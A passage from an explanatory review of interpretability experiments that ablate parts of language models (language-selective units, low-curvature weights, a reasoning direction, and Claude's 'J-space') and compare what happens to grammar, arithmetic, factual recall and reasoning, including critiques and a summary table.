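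The researchers could also largely predict which tasks the model would get worse at. They measured how strongly activations from four tasks engaged the low-curvature components in the intact model, and performance usually fell more on tasks that engaged them more strongly. Nobody can yet make a comparable prediction for the J-space.

This edit also resembles the reverse half of the dissociation in one respect, because it made ordinary prediction worse without a matching loss of reasoning. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, which adds about 0.18 to the average loss, so the model typically gave the correct next token about 17% less probability. Its logical reasoning hardly changed. However, a change in loss is hard to compare directly with a change in accuracy.

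### Removing units that respond to language

A more direct way to damage fluent writing is to target the parts of a model that process language. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find language areas in the brain. They gave models 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and selected the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. A unit is one component of the residual stream after one layer, so Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers and 4,096 components per layer, has 131,072 units.

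The researchers removed the top 1% of these units from ten models. The models' average score across three benchmarks of grammar and language understanding fell from 73.3% to 44.8%. Removing an equal number of random units reduced it only to 70.9%. Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating "fool" when its language units were removed, but still wrote the usual ending when random units were removed.

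In people, damage to the language areas can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues say this separation does not appear in language models, because a model without its language units can't understand its input and so can't do any task posed in words. They did not measure reasoning after removing the units. Their conclusion seems safe for a model that writes only "fool", but the experiment can't show whether reasoning survives the loss of language, because a model could in principle still be able to reason but have no way to read the question.

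Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt that the removed units form a language network. Some units have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even rounding these large values can badly damage a model. A method that looks for differences in activation may select these units, and zeroing them would cause severe damage whatever they represent. Random samples of 1% would contain few of them, so the random control can't rule out this explanation. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a statistic that divides each difference by its variability, so large values alone should not have been enough for a unit to be selected.

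Removing a narrower selection of units did far less harm. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that removing the top 1% of units for particular grammatical phenomena reduced performance by an average of 7.61%, compared with 1.68% for random units. This still supports the idea that some units matter more than others for grammar, even though writing did not collapse completely.

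AlKhamissi and colleagues tried the same approach for reasoning. They contrasted arithmetic on numbers between 100 and 200 with arithmetic on numbers up to 20, then removed the units that responded more to the harder problems. On multiple-choice maths questions, only three of ten models showed the expected larger losses on harder questions. In the clearest case, Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 32.1%, while removing random units left it at 41.6%. Several other models started only a few points above the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores had little room to fall.

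*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on 16 models with up to 90 billion parameters, found that removing the units selected for a task did not harm performance significantly more than removing random units. On maths questions, removing the least active units did more harm than removing the units selected for maths. Removing the maths units also harmed performance on questions about other people's beliefs more than removing the units selected for those questions, which suggests that a unit can respond to a task without being important for it.

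### Where arithmetic and recall belong

The table puts these removals beside the J-space experiment.

| What the researchers removed or reduced | What suffered | What survived or improved | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active J-space content (Anthropic) | Two-step questions, trivia, arithmetic without written steps | Most text prediction, questions about a passage, multiple-choice knowledge | Random directions on some tests; a smaller intact model |
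| The reasoning direction, by subtraction (Hong and colleagues) | Maths problems with changed details | Factual questions | Adding the direction, which had the opposite effect |
| Language-specific components (Zhao and colleagues) | Answering in the right language, after removal from the top layers | Maths, common sense and knowledge questions | Different layers and strengths, including amplification |
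| Low-curvature weights (Merullo and colleagues) | Recitation, arithmetic, facts from memory | Logic, questions with a source text | Another edit with a similar effect on ordinary text |
| Units selective for language (AlKhamissi and colleagues) | Grammar, understanding, coherent writing | No verbal task, by the researchers' account | Random units |
| Units selective for hard arithmetic (Jamaa and colleagues) | Maths, but no more than under random removal | No selective pattern | Random units and the least active units |

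Subtracting Hong and colleagues' direction, r, lowers performance on both arithmetic and reasoning. When Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature weights, arithmetic performance fell along with recall of memorised text. The second result is more informative about arithmetic, because Merullo and colleagues did not use arithmetic to choose the weights, although they did use memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. Hong and colleagues put GSM8K in the reasoning group before they computed r, so subtracting r could be expected to hurt similar problems.

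The results are compatible if a model solving a word problem uses separable processes to choose a calculation, carry it out and keep the result for the next step. The sheep example suggests that low-curvature weights matter mostly for the calculation itself. The J-space seems to matter for keeping the result, since Claude apparently did an addition outside it and then held the sum inside it. Hong and colleagues' direction may affect how the model sets up the problem, though they did not test this. Scoring the choice of operation and the calculation separately under all three interventions would test this division.

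Suppression experiments give less consistent results for recall. Subtracting the reasoning direction improves it, while suppressing the J-space damages both trivia answers and two-step reasoning. Removing language-specific components improves performance on both knowledge questions and maths. Hanna and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency may be because neither recall nor reasoning is a single ability with a single mechanism. In five models, they looked for circuits, the smallest sets of connections that preserve most of a model's performance on a task when activations from a misleading prompt replace those on all other connections. When they ran each circuit on other tasks, grammatical tasks grouped together, apart from tasks such as tracking objects in boxes, and recalling capitals formed its own group. In Llama 3 8B, the circuit for simple sums had little in common with any other,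 including the one for choosing a later year.

Even so, removing the J-space and removing low-curvature weights both damage recall of trivia and largely spare questions whose answer is in a supplied passage. Merullo and colleagues' comparison is especially clean because it uses the same benchmark for both conditions. Their edited model kept 83% of its TriviaQA score when answering from memory, and 95% when it also had the relevant Wikipedia page. This shared pattern makes it more likely that damaged recall explains part of the collapse on two-step questions under J-space suppression. It can't explain every failure, because suppression also disrupted decoding a Caesar cipher, which requires no facts about the world. Logic puzzles that state every necessary fact in the prompt would help measure how much of the collapse has other causes. OLMo-2 could still solve such puzzles after losing its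 low-curvature weights, and Claude could be tested on the same puzzles with its J-space suppressed.
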